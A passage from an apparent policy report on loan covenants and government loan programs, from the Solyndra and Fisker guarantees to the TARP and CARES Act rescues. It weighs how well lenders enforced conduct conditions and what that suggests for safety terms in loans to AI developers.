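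Borrowers bargain better when they have other sources of money. Most of the loans that Roberts and Sufi studied had no prepayment penalty, so a company could threaten to refinance elsewhere. Only 11 percent of renegotiations brought in a new lead lender, perhaps because the threat was usually enough.

### Environmental covenants

Promises about pollution are the best-studied conduct covenants in private loans. Nearly every loan includes one, because a promise to obey environmental law is standard. *Do banks care about their borrowers' pollution?*, a 2025 presentation, quotes a more demanding covenant, which requires the borrower to clean up a site if the lender reasonably believes that the borrower may have materially broken environmental law or that there is hazardous waste on its land. This requirement applies only if the resulting liability could exceed a set amount, so the lender could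 not use it to address harmful pollution that would cost less.

Jiang and three co-authors found that 42 percent of the loans they studied had at least one covenant requiring borrowers to disclose environmental problems, fix or prevent them, or hire outside auditors. Half of those loans required only disclosure, and none required only an audit.

The covenants' effect depended heavily on public enforcement. Borrowers with environmental covenants reduced their toxic releases more after taking the loan if they were in states where regulators inspected and penalized factories more often. In those states, the reductions were greater when the contract combined disclosure with audits or required action. Financial covenants had no such effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect closer supervision in general.

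This is probably because regulators find violations that the lender would otherwise miss, and because their fines make pollution a threat to the borrower's ability to repay. Consistent with the second reason, Jiang and co-authors found stronger results for companies at greater risk of bankruptcy. AI safety covenants would lack this support wherever no regulator inspects AI developers or fines them for unsafe conduct.

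Lenders can also change their own practices. Between 2003 and 2006, four of the largest US banks adopted the Equator Principles, a voluntary framework for managing environmental and social risk. *The Economic Consequences of Firms' Commitment to ESG Practices* (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance), by Amiram, Gavious and colleagues, compares the four banks' loans before and after adoption with loans from banks that adopted the principles later or never did. The adopting banks became about 19 percentage points more likely to include an environmental covenant, and their environmental clauses grew by about 160 words.

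In return, the interest margin on these loans fell by about 0.45 percentage points relative to the other banks' loans, or by 0.2 to 0.35 points in stricter comparisons meant to rule out a change in who was borrowing. In the year after the loan, the borrowers' emissions scores rose by about 8 points on a 100-point scale. That is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than Jiang's data on toxic releases because the score reflects a company's commitment to reducing emissions as well as its results.

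Amiram and colleagues also argue that the adopting banks enforced the new terms. When these banks' loans had environmental covenants, the chance of renegotiation within three years rose by about 39 percentage points and the chance of early termination by about 24 points. These increases are surprisingly large, given that only 33 percent of loans in the sample were renegotiated and 12 percent ended early. But Amiram and colleagues had covenant data for just 1,340 of the 17,643 loans and did not observe whether an environmental breach caused each change. Banks and borrowers renegotiate for many other reasons, so this is suggestive evidence of enforcement at best.

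### Sustainability-linked loans

The interest rate on a sustainability-linked loan depends on whether the borrower meets a non-financial target, such as a limit on its carbon emissions or its rate of workplace injuries. Missing the target normally raises the interest rate or removes a discount, rather than putting the borrower in default. This gives the lender a modest penalty of the kind that Constellation's contract lacks.

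In practice the penalties are tiny. Reorg (2023), a credit-data company, reported that the total adjustment in European loans to heavily indebted companies had settled at 7.5 to 10 basis points in either direction in 2022. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so 10 basis points on a $1 billion loan is $1 million a year. Moving from the full penalty to the full discount would save the borrower only $2 million a year, so if meeting the targets cost more than that, the company would save money by missing them. Digital Generation Systems' lenders raised its interest rate by ten times as much after a single financial breach.

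The industry's voluntary principles call for an economic consequence but don't specify its form, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. Early loans generally offered only a discount, so a borrower that missed its target paid the ordinary rate. Adding a penalty gives the lender an awkward incentive, because it earns more when the borrower misses its target. The firm notes that this can be a reputational problem for banks.

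*Who Benefits from Sustainability-linked Loans?* (Du, Harford and Shin, 2023) found that borrowers' ESG performance did not improve after they took a sustainability-linked loan, and their interest rates did not fall. The banks benefited at first by attracting more deposits. A later version, *Who Benefits from Sustainability-Linked Loans* (2026), found that banks that started making these loans later lost deposits as the public grew more worried about greenwashing, or misleading environmental claims.

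*ESG Lending* (Kim, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) found that ESG loans tended to go to companies that already had superior ESG records. Borrowers that were more open about their contract terms maintained their ESG performance, while the performance of less open borrowers got significantly worse. Both groups paid substantial fees for the loans, which makes sense if the ESG label was worth more to them than the interest discount.

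It is hard to tell how often the targets were easy or already met, partly because some borrowers disclose so little about them. Kim and colleagues' data suggest that many good performers were promising to continue what they were doing. Vague wording may be less of a problem. Klement's *Sustainability-linked loans with room for improvement* summarizes a 2022 study that found most targets measurable and relevant to the borrower's business, though such targets can still require no change.

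Banks do not seem to rely on sustainability-linked loans, which reward improvement, when they are worried about a borrower's conduct. Nguyen and Uzonwanne (2024) found that after unexpected environmental incidents, lenders charged higher interest, demanded more collateral and used financial covenants. They also became 11 percentage points less likely to offer sustainability-linked pricing to high-risk borrowers, the companies with the most room to improve.

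### Which covenants bind

Covenants are more likely to change what borrowers do when the lender can respond to a breach in several ways that would cost the borrower more than complying. A bank's threat is more believable if it can cut a credit line or limit the borrower's investment than if it can only call in the loan or add a few basis points of interest. The lender also needs to be able to find out about the breach cheaply, from audited accounts or a regulator's inspection, and to lose something if it does nothing.

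A covenant can't improve a borrower's behavior much if the lender sets the target at a level the borrower has already reached, or lends only to companies that would have behaved well anyway. For a safety covenant, someone would need to measure the borrower's practices before the loan and set a requirement above them. Otherwise, even perfect compliance would be little evidence that the covenant changed anything.

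Even a well-designed covenant depends on the market for loans. Murfin describes how lenders abandoned financial covenants in large numbers when credit was easy between 2002 and 2006, even though those covenants protected their own money, and then tightened them again. A government that wanted stricter safety terms than private lenders demand would have the most trouble getting them during an investment boom, when AI developers can most easily borrow elsewhere.

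## How did the energy and shipbuilding guarantee programs police their borrowers?

The US government has lent to risky companies for decades, so it has a much longer record of enforcing loan terms than the banks that make sustainability-linked loans. After 2009, the Department of Energy backed about $30 billion of loans to energy and car companies and lost a small share of it. Its worst loss came when officials kept releasing money to a failing borrower, and it lost much less when they stopped payments early. The federal shipbuilding guarantee program had sensible financial requirements, but officials waived some of them for borrowers that didn't qualify.

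### What DOE can demand

Before DOE lends, its rules in the Code of Federal Regulations require the borrower to pledge whatever collateral DOE considers necessary, which can include property unrelated to the project. The rules also forbid subordination, which means letting another creditor collect before DOE, though DOE may share the first claim with other lenders.

Suppose a bankrupt company owes DOE $300 million and a bank $100 million, and its factory sells for $100 million. If the two lenders rank equally, they split the proceeds in proportion to their loans, so DOE collects $75 million and the bank $25 million. If the bank ranks first, it collects the whole $100 million and DOE gets nothing.

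The owners must also put a significant amount of their own money into the project, which gives them a stronger reason to run it well. A loan can legally cover up to 80 percent of the eligible costs, but 40 to 60 percent is more common, according to the U.S. Department of Energy.

Borrowers must keep detailed records, including the documents supporting each draw on the loan, their contracts with customers, and their permits. DOE can examine these records, as can the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). DOE and the borrower must also agree on what information to make public. A lender could use a similar negotiation to require an AI developer to publish reports of safety incidents.

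The borrower pays the outside advisers, who often include independent engineers, but they work solely for DOE. This is a useful model for AI evaluations because the lender would choose the evaluators and the developer would pay them. However, the advisers still depend on the borrower for much of their information.

DOE can tie draws to construction milestones or pay out the whole loan at once. A single payout is simpler but leaves DOE no later payments to withhold. Once the project is running, the loan servicer mostly collects payments, protects the collateral and reports on the loan at least once a year.

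The budget for monitoring is small. Borrowers pay an annual monitoring fee of at most $500,000, however large the loan. If a project runs into trouble, DOE can bill the borrower for the extra work, but the borrower may by then be unable to pay.

The rules also give DOE a lot of discretion. The Secretary of Energy can waive a rule for a borrower, unless the statute also requires it, by finding that the waiver is clearly in the government's best interest. The Secretary must consult the White House Office of Management and Budget and the Treasury only if the change would substantially alter the loan's financial terms. If DOE put a safety condition in these rules, the Secretary could probably waive it for one borrower without consulting either office.

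Fraud by a commercial lender can void a DOE guarantee, but DOE must honor the guarantee even if the borrower lied to get it. DOE therefore needs to catch a borrower's false statements before the money goes out.

### How DOE checked Solyndra's application

Solyndra made cylindrical solar panels in Fremont, California. In September 2009 it became the first company to close a loan guarantee under DOE's program. The $535 million loan and $198 million from the owners would pay for a second factory, Fab 2, according to IJGlobal. The Federal Financing Bank made the loan.

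DOE examined the project at some length. An internal credit committee sent the application back for more work, the rating agency Fitch assessed it, and the engineering firm R.W. Beck served as independent engineer and market consultant. Energy Secretary Steven Chu later told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that private investors had put nearly $1 billion into the company after their own reviews.

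In August 2009, a DOE staff member warned by email that Solyndra's financial model showed cash running out in September 2011, even if nothing went wrong. Solyndra filed for bankruptcy that month. Chu testified that the email was about the cash flow of the new factory, not the whole company, and that further analysis had resolved the problem. The dates also match partly by coincidence, because Solyndra ran out of cash in October 2010 and needed a rescue to survive until September 2011.

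According to Power Magazine's *OIG*, about a week before closing, another employee pointed senior officials to a DOE forecast that rooftop solar systems would cost $2.50 per watt in 2015. Solyndra's product was projected to cost $3.19. Customers would have had little reason to pay the difference, so the gap was a warning that the company might not be able to repay.

Officials rushed the Solyndra loan. The White House and DOE had scheduled a groundbreaking for September 4, with Vice President Biden appearing by video, before the Office of Management and Budget began its formal review of the loan's cost. *The Solyndra Failure* (2012), written by the Republican staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, reports that this review took nine days, compared with an average of 28 for later loans. The Treasury's inspector general also concluded that the department's consultation on the loan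 was rushed. The House inquiry did not substantiate the more serious allegation that the loan was a reward for a campaign fundraiser.

Solyndra also misled DOE about its sales, which was the main finding of the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy’s Loan Guarantee to Solyndra, Inc* (2015), after a four-year investigation with the FBI. The company had told DOE that four sales contracts would bring in over $1.4 billion in five years. At least one of those customers had already told Solyndra that it would buy no more panels without a large discount.

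By the time the loan closed, Solyndra privately regarded its sales contracts as broken. All seven of its contract customers had bought panels below the contract price or received offers to do so, and the company forecast that they would buy less than half of the promised volumes through 2011. Government Executive's *Energy Report* (2015) quotes the Inspector General's finding that nobody at the company explicitly told DOE any of this before closing.

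DOE missed some clues it did receive. In June 2009, Solyndra sent it a contract amendment that canceled a customer's obligation to buy more panels. DOE's consultant didn't explain how important this was, and later wrote in a monitoring memo that the customer still had to buy more than $300 million of panels. Loan staff told investigators they had felt tremendous pressure to process applications, which may help explain why they didn't look more closely.

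The Inspector General judged that some Solyndra officials were at best reckless and at worst deliberately deceived DOE. The former chief executive's lawyer denied that anyone at the company made false statements and blamed the collapse on cheap, subsidized Chinese panels. The Justice Department brought no charges. Both explanations could be partly right, since a fall in panel prices would hurt even an honest company. But if DOE had known about the discounts, it would have known much earlier how exposed Solyndra was.

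The investigation began because Solyndra had told DOE that it had firm sales contracts, but told investors in a December 2009 filing for a planned share offering that its customers made no firm commitment until they placed an order. DOE still had at least $249 million of the loan left to pay out at the time. Comparing the two accounts would have taken DOE almost no effort, and a lender to an AI developer could similarly compare what the developer reports privately with what it publishes about its models.

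### Why the draws continued

DOE paid Solyndra about $286 million in the first six months. In March 2010, the company's auditors warned of substantial doubt about whether it could stay in business. DOE paid it another $121.9 million between April and September.

DOE's monitoring focused on the construction of the factory, which was going well. When the Office of Management and Budget asked about the auditors' warning, DOE sent a three-page analysis reporting that the project was on schedule and under budget. But the factory's parent company was its only customer and its main equipment supplier. One budget official pointed out that the parent's worsening finances could affect the project even if construction was on track.

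Solyndra, the parent company, sold its panels for an average of $3.24 per watt, while leading competitors charged $1.95. One analyst estimated that the panels cost $6.29 per watt to make. Unless the new factory cut costs dramatically, finishing it on time would increase Solyndra's losses.

According to the Center for Public Integrity, the restructuring officer who investigated Solyndra's finances during its bankruptcy found that it had spent the entire loan as the loan documents required. Solyndra also built what it promised, yet it repaid almost none of the loan. A lender can verify every milestone and still lose its money if the milestones don't measure the borrower's ability to repay. An AI developer could likewise complete every required evaluation while its model remained dangerous in a way that none of them tested.

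DOE also had too few people watching the loan. It did not hire anyone to lead its monitoring until August 2010, almost a year after closing. In April 2010, DOE's finance chief wrote that the head of the loan office had admitted its monitoring was inadequate. Staff were busy approving new loans before a deadline in the 2009 stimulus law and considering a second guarantee for Solyndra, worth $469 million. The House committee's Republican staff wanted to embarrass the administration, but their case on monitoring is fairly strong because it relies on emails and payment records.

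DOE argued that auditors often give such warnings to young companies, but its own director of risk management replied that not every start-up gets one. If DOE had stopped the draws in April 2010, it would have paid out roughly $240 million less. The saving might have been somewhat smaller, because DOE's collateral would have been an unfinished factory.

### The 2011 restructuring

When Solyndra ran out of cash, DOE had to either change the loan terms or let the company fail. In February 2011 it agreed to a restructuring in which two investors, Argonaut Private Equity and Madrone Capital Partners, added $75 million. The Washington Times (2011) reported that in a liquidation, the investors would recover that money before DOE recovered anything. Energy Secretary Steven Chu argued that an immediate bankruptcy would have made default certain and left DOE with an unfinished plant, while new money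 gave the company a chance.

The Energy Policy Act forbids subordination, as DOE's outside lawyers had written in a memo. DOE's own lawyers concluded that the department could still subordinate a loan after issuing the guarantee, but they began this analysis only after DOE had reached the deal. The outside lawyers later described DOE's opinion as the best case possible based on a reasonable interpretation, while the Treasury's lawyers disagreed with it.

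DOE also had to persuade the Office of Management and Budget, which first classed the deal as a modification. That would have required funding for any increase in the loan's expected cost. After DOE objected, budget officials accepted that the deal was a workout, meaning an attempt to recover more from a loan already in trouble. Budget staff told the House investigators that further analysis from DOE had changed their minds.

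The rescue probably cost taxpayers money. A January 2011 analysis by the Office of Management and Budget estimated that liquidating Solyndra immediately would lose $141 million, according to Physics Today's *DOE support of Solyndra cost US government a half-billion dollars* (2012). By 2012 the government expected to recover only $24 million of a $527 million loan. The $141 million estimate is uncertain because it depends on what a buyer would have paid for a specialized factory while panel prices were falling.

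Subordination explains only a modest part of the loss, because the investors' priority covered $75 million and could have cost DOE little more than that. DOE lost far more because Solyndra's business was worth so little and because the company kept drawing on the loan, eventually taking about $528 million. In August 2011 DOE refused to support a second rescue, and Solyndra closed and laid off 1,100 workers.

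The legal argument may matter more for a safety condition than the $75 million. Congress had put the ban on subordination in the statute, and DOE still found a way around it when enforcing it would probably have ended the project. A term that appears only in a loan agreement would be much easier to waive.

### Stopping the money at Fisker and Abound

DOE handled two other troubled borrowers better. It approved a loan of about $529 million to Fisker Automotive, which was developing plug-in hybrid cars, but stopped lending at $192 million when the company missed its milestones. DOE also guaranteed a $400 million loan to Abound Solar, a panel maker in Colorado, and cut the company off in 2011 after it had borrowed about $70 million. Both companies later went bankrupt.

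| Borrower | Approved | Paid out | Share paid out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solyndra | $535 million | About $528 million | 99% |
| Fisker | $529 million | $192 million | 36% |
| Abound Solar | $400 million | About $70 million | 18% |

DOE recovered $53 million from Fisker and lost $139 million. If it had paid out the full loan and recovered the same amount, it would have lost $476 million. Fisker might have survived with the rest of the money, so the difference of $337 million is an upper estimate of what stopping the draws saved.

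The part of the loan that DOE had not yet paid out protected it better than collateral did. DOE recovered about 28 percent of what it had paid Fisker and expected to get back about 5 percent from Solyndra. It had lent $50 million to Vehicle Production Group, a van maker that shut down in 2013. Another company bought that loan for $3 million, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *DOE Failed to Catch Solyndra’s Misrepresentations*. When a young manufacturer fails, its unfinished products and specialized equipment may be worth little to anyone else.

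Fisker's milestones worked partly because they tracked the product, so the company couldn't hide that its cars were late. Solyndra could finish its factory on time and still be unable to sell panels at a profit. Stopping payments when a borrower misses a milestone is more useful the more closely the milestone matches what the lender cares about.

Stopping draws can still push a struggling company into bankruptcy, and officials may hesitate to do it if they expect to be blamed.

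### Borrowers that repaid

Tesla borrowed $465 million from the same DOE program as Fisker to build its Model S electric sedan. It repaid the loan in May 2013, years ahead of schedule, which ended its covenants. Nissan finished repaying its loan in 2017, and Ford repaid $5.9 billion by June 2022.

Congress had required companies taking these loans to promise that their vehicles would be at least 25 percent more fuel efficient than comparable 2005 models. This requirement resembles a safety condition more than a financial covenant does, because it concerns what the company makes. Regulators had been measuring fuel economy for decades, so DOE didn't need to invent a test, but no measure of an AI model's safety is as settled as miles per gallon.

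Tesla's loan also shows that a lender gains little from a borrower's success. DOE received only principal and interest even though Tesla became very valuable, while a failure like Solyndra could cost it almost the whole loan.

### Relying on a safety regulator at Vogtle

DOE guaranteed up to $12 billion of loans for two reactors at the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia. It made its first commitments in 2010 but closed no loans until 2014, two years after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed the project. DOE's current rules likewise require a borrower to have obtained its regulatory approvals, or at least applied for them, and to comply with federal, state and local requirements.

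This arrangement spared DOE from judging whether the reactors were safe. The Commission had nuclear engineers, written standards and its own inspectors at the site. It could also stop the owners from loading fuel, whether or not they owed DOE money, and its safety requirements would continue after they repaid the loan.

The license did little to protect the project's budget. The reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than twice the original estimate. DOE was fairly safe anyway because the main borrower, Georgia Power, is a regulated utility that can recover much of its cost from customers.

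A lender to an AI developer could copy the Vogtle approach only if a competent body had already examined the developer's models. Without such a body, the loan might be the developer's only reason to comply, which was never the case at Vogtle.

### Problems that auditors kept finding

DOE strengthened its monitoring after Solyndra, but slowly. In 2014, GAO found that the loan office had still not filled important monitoring positions or finished its policies for managing risk across all its loans. Staff also didn't always follow the existing policies for individual loans. By then DOE had backed about $30 billion of loans, and borrowers had received most of the money.

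GAO seems to have been more positive about DOE's checks before lending. In 2015 a DOE spokesman said GAO had found these checks at least as rigorous as those in the private sector. Approving a loan is a visible task with a deadline, while monitoring takes years and attracts attention mainly when it fails. Ongoing safety conditions would depend mostly on monitoring.

In December 2024, DOE's Inspector General warned that the loan office lacked an adequate system for managing its contractors' conflicts of interest, and that a consultant could therefore advise DOE on a loan while also working for the company that wanted it. The Inspector General urged DOE to pause new lending until it had such a system. The loan office disputed the findings. AI evaluation might be especially prone to such conflicts because few organizations have the necessary skills, and many of them work with the developers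 they would be judging.

### Waivers in the ship program

The Maritime Administration, part of the Department of Transportation, guarantees loans for building ships in American shipyards. The program is called Title XI, after the part of the Merchant Marine Act that created it. As in DOE's program, borrowers must meet financial tests and show that their project is economically sound.

American Classic Voyages won guarantees of $1.1 billion to build two large cruise ships in Mississippi. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2001, after the September 11 attacks reduced travel. Neither ship was finished, and the government had to pay $187 million on the guaranteed debt.

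GAO reviewed the shipbuilding program in 2003 and found that the Maritime Administration had waived or modified some financial requirements to approve borrowers that didn't meet them all. The agency's regulations allowed this, but it had also failed to follow its own rules and practices for monitoring projects and releasing money, so it had weak protection both before and after lending.

The attacks hurt many travel companies, and a stricter lender might have lost money on this one too. But financial requirements exist partly to help a borrower survive a bad year. By waiving them, the Maritime Administration accepted more risk at the start, when it had the most power to refuse.

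GAO also criticized the Maritime Administration because, unlike private ship lenders, it did not separate the people who approved loans from those who monitored them. An official who has argued for a loan may find it hard to admit later that the borrower is failing. DOE now has a separate division for monitoring loans, but it hired someone to lead that work after Solyndra had already received most of its money.

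The ship program was also meant to keep American shipyards busy. Turning down a borrower meant fewer ships and fewer jobs, so waiving a requirement could seem to serve the program's goals. A government that lent to AI developers to speed up domestic AI would be similarly tempted to waive any safety condition that threatened to delay a project.

### How much did the energy programs lose?

In 2015, DOE put losses at 2 percent of its $30 billion portfolio, or about $600 million, according to Government Executive. Most of that came from Solyndra. Borrowers had already repaid about $6 billion, including more than $1.1 billion of interest. These figures don't support critics of DOE's lending, who often treat Solyndra as proof that the whole program failed.

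Congress had expected much larger losses. Chu told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that it set aside nearly $10 billion to cover possible losses because new technologies are risky and private lenders often avoid them. *Hold that subpoena* (pv magazine, 2012) quotes a White House spokesman as saying that an independent review in 2012 found less risk in the portfolio than Congress had planned for. A program like this should have some failures, because if every borrower repaid, DOE would probably be lending to companies that didn't need its help.

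The 2 percent figure makes the program look somewhat better than it should, because it counts only losses up to 2015, when many of the loans still had decades to run. As of late 2014, GAO estimated the portfolio's lifetime cost to the government, including expected future defaults, at about $2.2 billion. The comparison with the $10 billion reserve is also generous, because DOE lent much less than Congress had allowed. In the car program, for example, it approved about $8.4 billion of a possible $25 billion.

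Many of the loans were also fairly safe. Ford was a large, established company, and DOE backed major wind farms as well as start-ups. These borrowers might have repaid under almost any monitoring, so the low losses are only weak evidence that DOE policed its borrowers well. Solyndra and Fisker are better tests of its policing because both were failing while DOE still had money to withhold.

Repayment is also a poor guide to whether a safety condition would work. A lender eventually notices missed payments, but if a borrower skipped a safety test and kept paying on time, the loan would look healthy in DOE's accounts.

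## What happened when emergency loans came with conditions on corporate conduct?

A company that would fail without a loan can hardly refuse the lender's conditions, so a rescue ought to be the easiest time for a government to change how a company behaves, though officials may have only weeks to write the terms. Some members of Congress want to rule out bailouts of AI companies, but since 1971 the US government has lent to or guaranteed loans for struggling companies, including an aircraft maker, a carmaker, airlines, banks and a trucking firm. There are few documented breaches of the clearest conditions, such as bans on dividends, but in the most recent program auditors found that officials were barely checking for them.

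### Lockheed's guarantee

Lockheed, a major defense contractor, was close to bankruptcy in 1971. It had spent heavily on a new passenger jet and had lost $484 million over several years in contract disputes with the Defense Department. Then Rolls-Royce, which made the jet's engines, announced that it was going into receivership. Congress narrowly agreed to guarantee up to $250 million of loans, according to GAO's *Guidelines For Rescuing Large Failing Firms And Municipalities* (1984).

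The Treasury Secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission made up the board that ran the program. Before guaranteeing a loan, they had to find that the economy would suffer without it, that Lockheed couldn't borrow elsewhere, and that its earnings and collateral made repayment reasonably likely. Lockheed was not allowed to pay dividends on its common stock. The board could inspect the company's books, block sales of its assets and change its management.

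The lending banks also let the government collect first. GAO's *Implementation of Emergency Loan Guarantee Act* (1977) reports that Lockheed had pledged assets worth $178.7 million in 1975 and owed only $80 million of guaranteed debt by April 1977. That October, Lockheed replaced the guarantee with an ordinary bank credit line, about eleven weeks before the guarantee was due to expire.

The outside audits of Lockheed started late. In September 1971, GAO was still asserting its right to examine the company's books, although Lockheed had already received a substantial part of the guaranteed money (GAO 1971).

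The conditions also did not address Lockheed's worst conduct, which was paying foreign officials and political organizations to win business abroad. In August 1975, a Senate committee asked GAO to find out more about these payments. None of the main conditions in GAO's history of the program dealt with how Lockheed won its orders. The board's job was to protect the government's money, and payments that brought in business might have helped Lockheed repay its loans.

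### Chrysler's concessions

Chrysler employed 134,000 people in 1979 and lost $1.1 billion that year. Congress authorized $1.5 billion in loan guarantees for the company, which used $1.2 billion. The board overseeing the guarantees resembled Lockheed's, except that the head of GAO replaced the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission as a voting member, and the Labor and Transportation Secretaries joined as nonvoting members.

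Unlike Lockheed, Chrysler had no rescue plan of its own when it asked for help, so Congress wrote much of the plan into the law. Workers, managers, banks, suppliers, dealers and state governments all had to contribute. The law set a suggested amount for each group, which the board could adjust. Chrysler paid off more than $600 million of debt at 30 cents on the dollar, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Chrysler Bail-Out Bust*, which criticized the rescue. Those lenders therefore gave up more than $420 million. Other lenders exchanged nearly $700 million of debt for shares that paid no dividends.

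The lenders agreed because they expected to recover even less in a bankruptcy. A bank that was owed $100 million and expected to recover $25 million might accept $30 million, but not $20 million. GAO advises governments to consider this limit when they ask for concessions. Similarly, a failing AI developer would accept a burdensome safety condition if the alternative were closure, but it would have much less reason to accept one after it recovered.

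Chrysler needed the board's approval for its operating and financing plans, for asset sales above $5 million and for contracts of $10 million or more, so both sides knew which decisions needed approval. GAO recommends that officials reject a plan they consider too risky and ask the company for another, rather than write one themselves, because writing it could make them responsible for the outcome.

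The government also received warrants, which gave it the right to buy 14.4 million Chrysler shares at $13 each and so profit if the share price rose above that. Chrysler repaid its guaranteed loans in the summer of 1983, seven years before the 1990 deadline. That September, the government sold the warrants back to Chrysler for $311 million, or about $21.60 for each share they covered.

GAO argues that compensation like this gives a borrower a reason to repay quickly. Quick repayment helps a lender recover its money but is less useful if the lender wants to keep influencing the borrower, since the board's controls depended on the guarantee.

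Chrysler's recovery is also weaker evidence for the conditions than it looks. The Congressional Research Service's *Chrysler Corporation Loan Guarantee Act of 1979* notes that some critics credited limits on Japanese car exports to the United States, which the US government had pressed for. GAO's account of the program is favorable, but the head of GAO had helped run the program.

### The board that said no to United

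After the September 11 attacks, Congress created the Air Transportation Stabilization Board to guarantee up to $10 billion in loans to airlines. In December 2002, the board refused the largest request it had received, a $1.8 billion guarantee for United Airlines. It found United's business plan "not financially sound", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *United's loan request rejected*. The board had conditionally approved about half as much for US Airways.

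United entered what was then the largest airline bankruptcy in US history. It applied twice more, and the board refused both requests in June 2004. The board turned down a $1.6 billion guarantee largely because airlines could by then borrow more easily from private lenders, CFO magazine reported, and then rejected a reduced request for $1.1 billion. FlightGlobal quoted the board as saying that a guarantee for United was "not a necessary part" of keeping a viable aviation system. United left bankruptcy in 2006 without a guarantee.

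The board was strict with small airlines too. It voted unanimously against a $17 million guarantee for Great Plains Airlines (Treasury Department, *ATSB Decision on Great Plains Airlines*). By June 2004 it had approved only seven guarantees, according to its refusal letter to United (Air Transportation Stabilization Board, 2004). Airlines got less than half of what they asked for, and the board used just under 16 percent of the $10 billion (NBC News, *U.S. board frugal with loans to airlines*).

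The Maritime Administration, by contrast, waived financial requirements for shipbuilders that did not meet them. It was trying to keep shipyards busy. The airline board had no similar goal, and it could refuse an airline without stopping air travel because other carriers could take over many of its passengers. Officials might find it harder to refuse an AI developer that the government relied on.

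### Bankers' pay and the rush to repay

In 2008 Congress created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), a $700 billion fund that the Treasury used largely to put capital into banks. In February 2009 Congress tightened the program's limits on bonuses and other executive pay. The new rules covered banks that had already taken the money as well as future recipients, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Overview of the Executive Compensation Provisions* (2009).

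At the same time, Congress made it easier for banks to leave the program. Banks had previously needed to raise private capital before repaying, but they could now ask their regulators for permission to repay early, DS News reported.

Many banks repaid their TARP money within months. Wilson and Wu (2012) found in *Escaping TARP* that banks that had paid their chief executives a lot in 2008 were significantly more likely to leave the program in 2009. Larger banks and those with more capital and fewer bad loans were also more likely to leave early. Such banks tend to pay their executives more, so the effect of the pay limits is hard to isolate. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2009) lists other reasons to repay, including less government influence and the chance to buy back the government's warrants cheaply.

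More direct evidence comes from the program's inspector general, who found that three of the largest banks, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and PNC, pressed for easier repayment terms partly to avoid the pay limits, and that regulators agreed to them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators bent TARP rules*. The regulators had wanted the banks to issue more common stock, which absorbs losses. According to the audit, as quoted in Truthout's *Banks Successfully Lobbied for Weaker Bailout Repayment Rules*, the banks balked and offered cheaper substitutes that gave less protection.

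The pay limits were meant to restrain bankers, but they may therefore have left the banks somewhat less safe. The executives who decided when to repay were losing pay under the limits, while the risk from a thinner cushion against losses fell mostly on other people. An AI developer's managers could likewise repay a public loan to escape a safety condition, even if keeping the loan would be cheaper for the company.

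Congress barred banks from paying bonuses for the period when the ban had covered an employee, even after they repaid, according to Bank Director. For example, a bank that repaid at the end of June could pay a covered executive a bonus for July to December, but not for January to June. This stopped banks from avoiding the ban by delaying bonuses until they had left the program, but it did not restrict pay for work done after repayment.

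The government also expected the rescued banks to lend more but did not firmly require it. Boston University's *Why Are Banks Rushing to Repay TARP* quotes an expert who thought the government could do little while banks stayed "within the letter of the law".

### Pandemic loans

The CARES Act of March 2020 let the Treasury lend up to $46 billion to airlines, related firms and businesses critical to national security. The Treasury received 267 applications and signed 35 loans worth $21.9 billion, according to GAO's *Lessons Learned from CARES Act Loan Program for Aviation* (2020). Borrowers seem to have drawn much less, since a later audit puts the total lent at $2.7 billion.

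That audit came from the Special Inspector General for Pandemic Recovery (SIGPR), an office Congress created to oversee the lending. SIGPR's *Weaknesses in Treasury's CARES Act Loan Monitoring* (2023) examined 17 borrowers and graded how well the Treasury monitored each kind of condition.

| Condition | SIGPR's grade for the monitoring |
|---|---|
| Pay interest and principal | High |
| Limit the pay of people who earned more than $425,000 in 2019 | Medium |
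| Keep collateral worth at least 1.6 times the loan | Medium |
| Pay no dividends and buy back no shares until 12 months after repayment | Low |
| Spend none of the loan on lobbying | Very low |
| Carry the insurance normal for the industry | Very low |
| Pay taxes and other important obligations | None |

A low grade meant that the Treasury accepted a borrower's word without documents. Each quarter, borrowers answered 26 questions in an online system, and those in the sample attached an average of three documents. The question meant to cover lobbying did not mention it.

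SIGPR also found no sign that anyone at the Treasury had reviewed the answers between July 2021 and March 2022. The Treasury replied that it had paused the reviews because it was short of staff and had more urgent work. But SIGPR had interviewed Treasury officials several times during those months, and they had not mentioned a pause.

The ban on dividends and buybacks is a very simple condition. Shareholders and journalists would soon notice if a listed airline broke it, and Treasury staff reviewed the public filings of listed borrowers. Many of the other borrowers were small private companies that publish no accounts. The lack of reported violations is therefore decent evidence that the listed companies complied, but very little evidence that the private ones did.

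The ban was also better designed than the bank pay limits in that it lasted for a year after repayment, so a company could not repay the loan and start buying back shares the next day.

The act also restricted layoffs. Borrowers had to keep their March 2020 workforce "to the extent practicable" until the end of September 2020, and could not cut it by more than 10 percent. An auditor could check the 10 percent limit from payroll records, but would struggle to prove that a company had broken the "practicable" requirement. The Treasury's monitoring program started with the last quarter of 2020, after the layoff rule had expired.

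The separate pandemic loan program for small businesses had no such ban. Some listed companies took loans meant to help them pay their employees and also paid out millions in dividends and buybacks. A lawyer explains in McCarter & English's *Publicly traded firms paid dividends, bought their own stock* that the program required companies only to decide in good faith that they needed the money. A profitable company could plausibly claim to have met that test in the spring of 2020, when nobody knew how bad the pandemic would get.

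Nine of the 35 direct loans were in default by January 2025, with about $49.7 million outstanding, according to SIGPR's *Quarterly Report to the United States Congress* (2025). SIGPR was due to close that March, before most of the loans it oversaw came due later in the year. It had asked Congress for five more years.

### The loan to YRC

The trucking firm YRC, which renamed itself Yellow in 2021, got $700 million, or 95 percent of what the Treasury lent to businesses it considered critical to national security. The two main ways to qualify were to hold a defense contract of the highest priority or a top-secret clearance for the company's facilities, and YRC had neither. It qualified through a third route, which let the Defense Secretary certify a company as critical.

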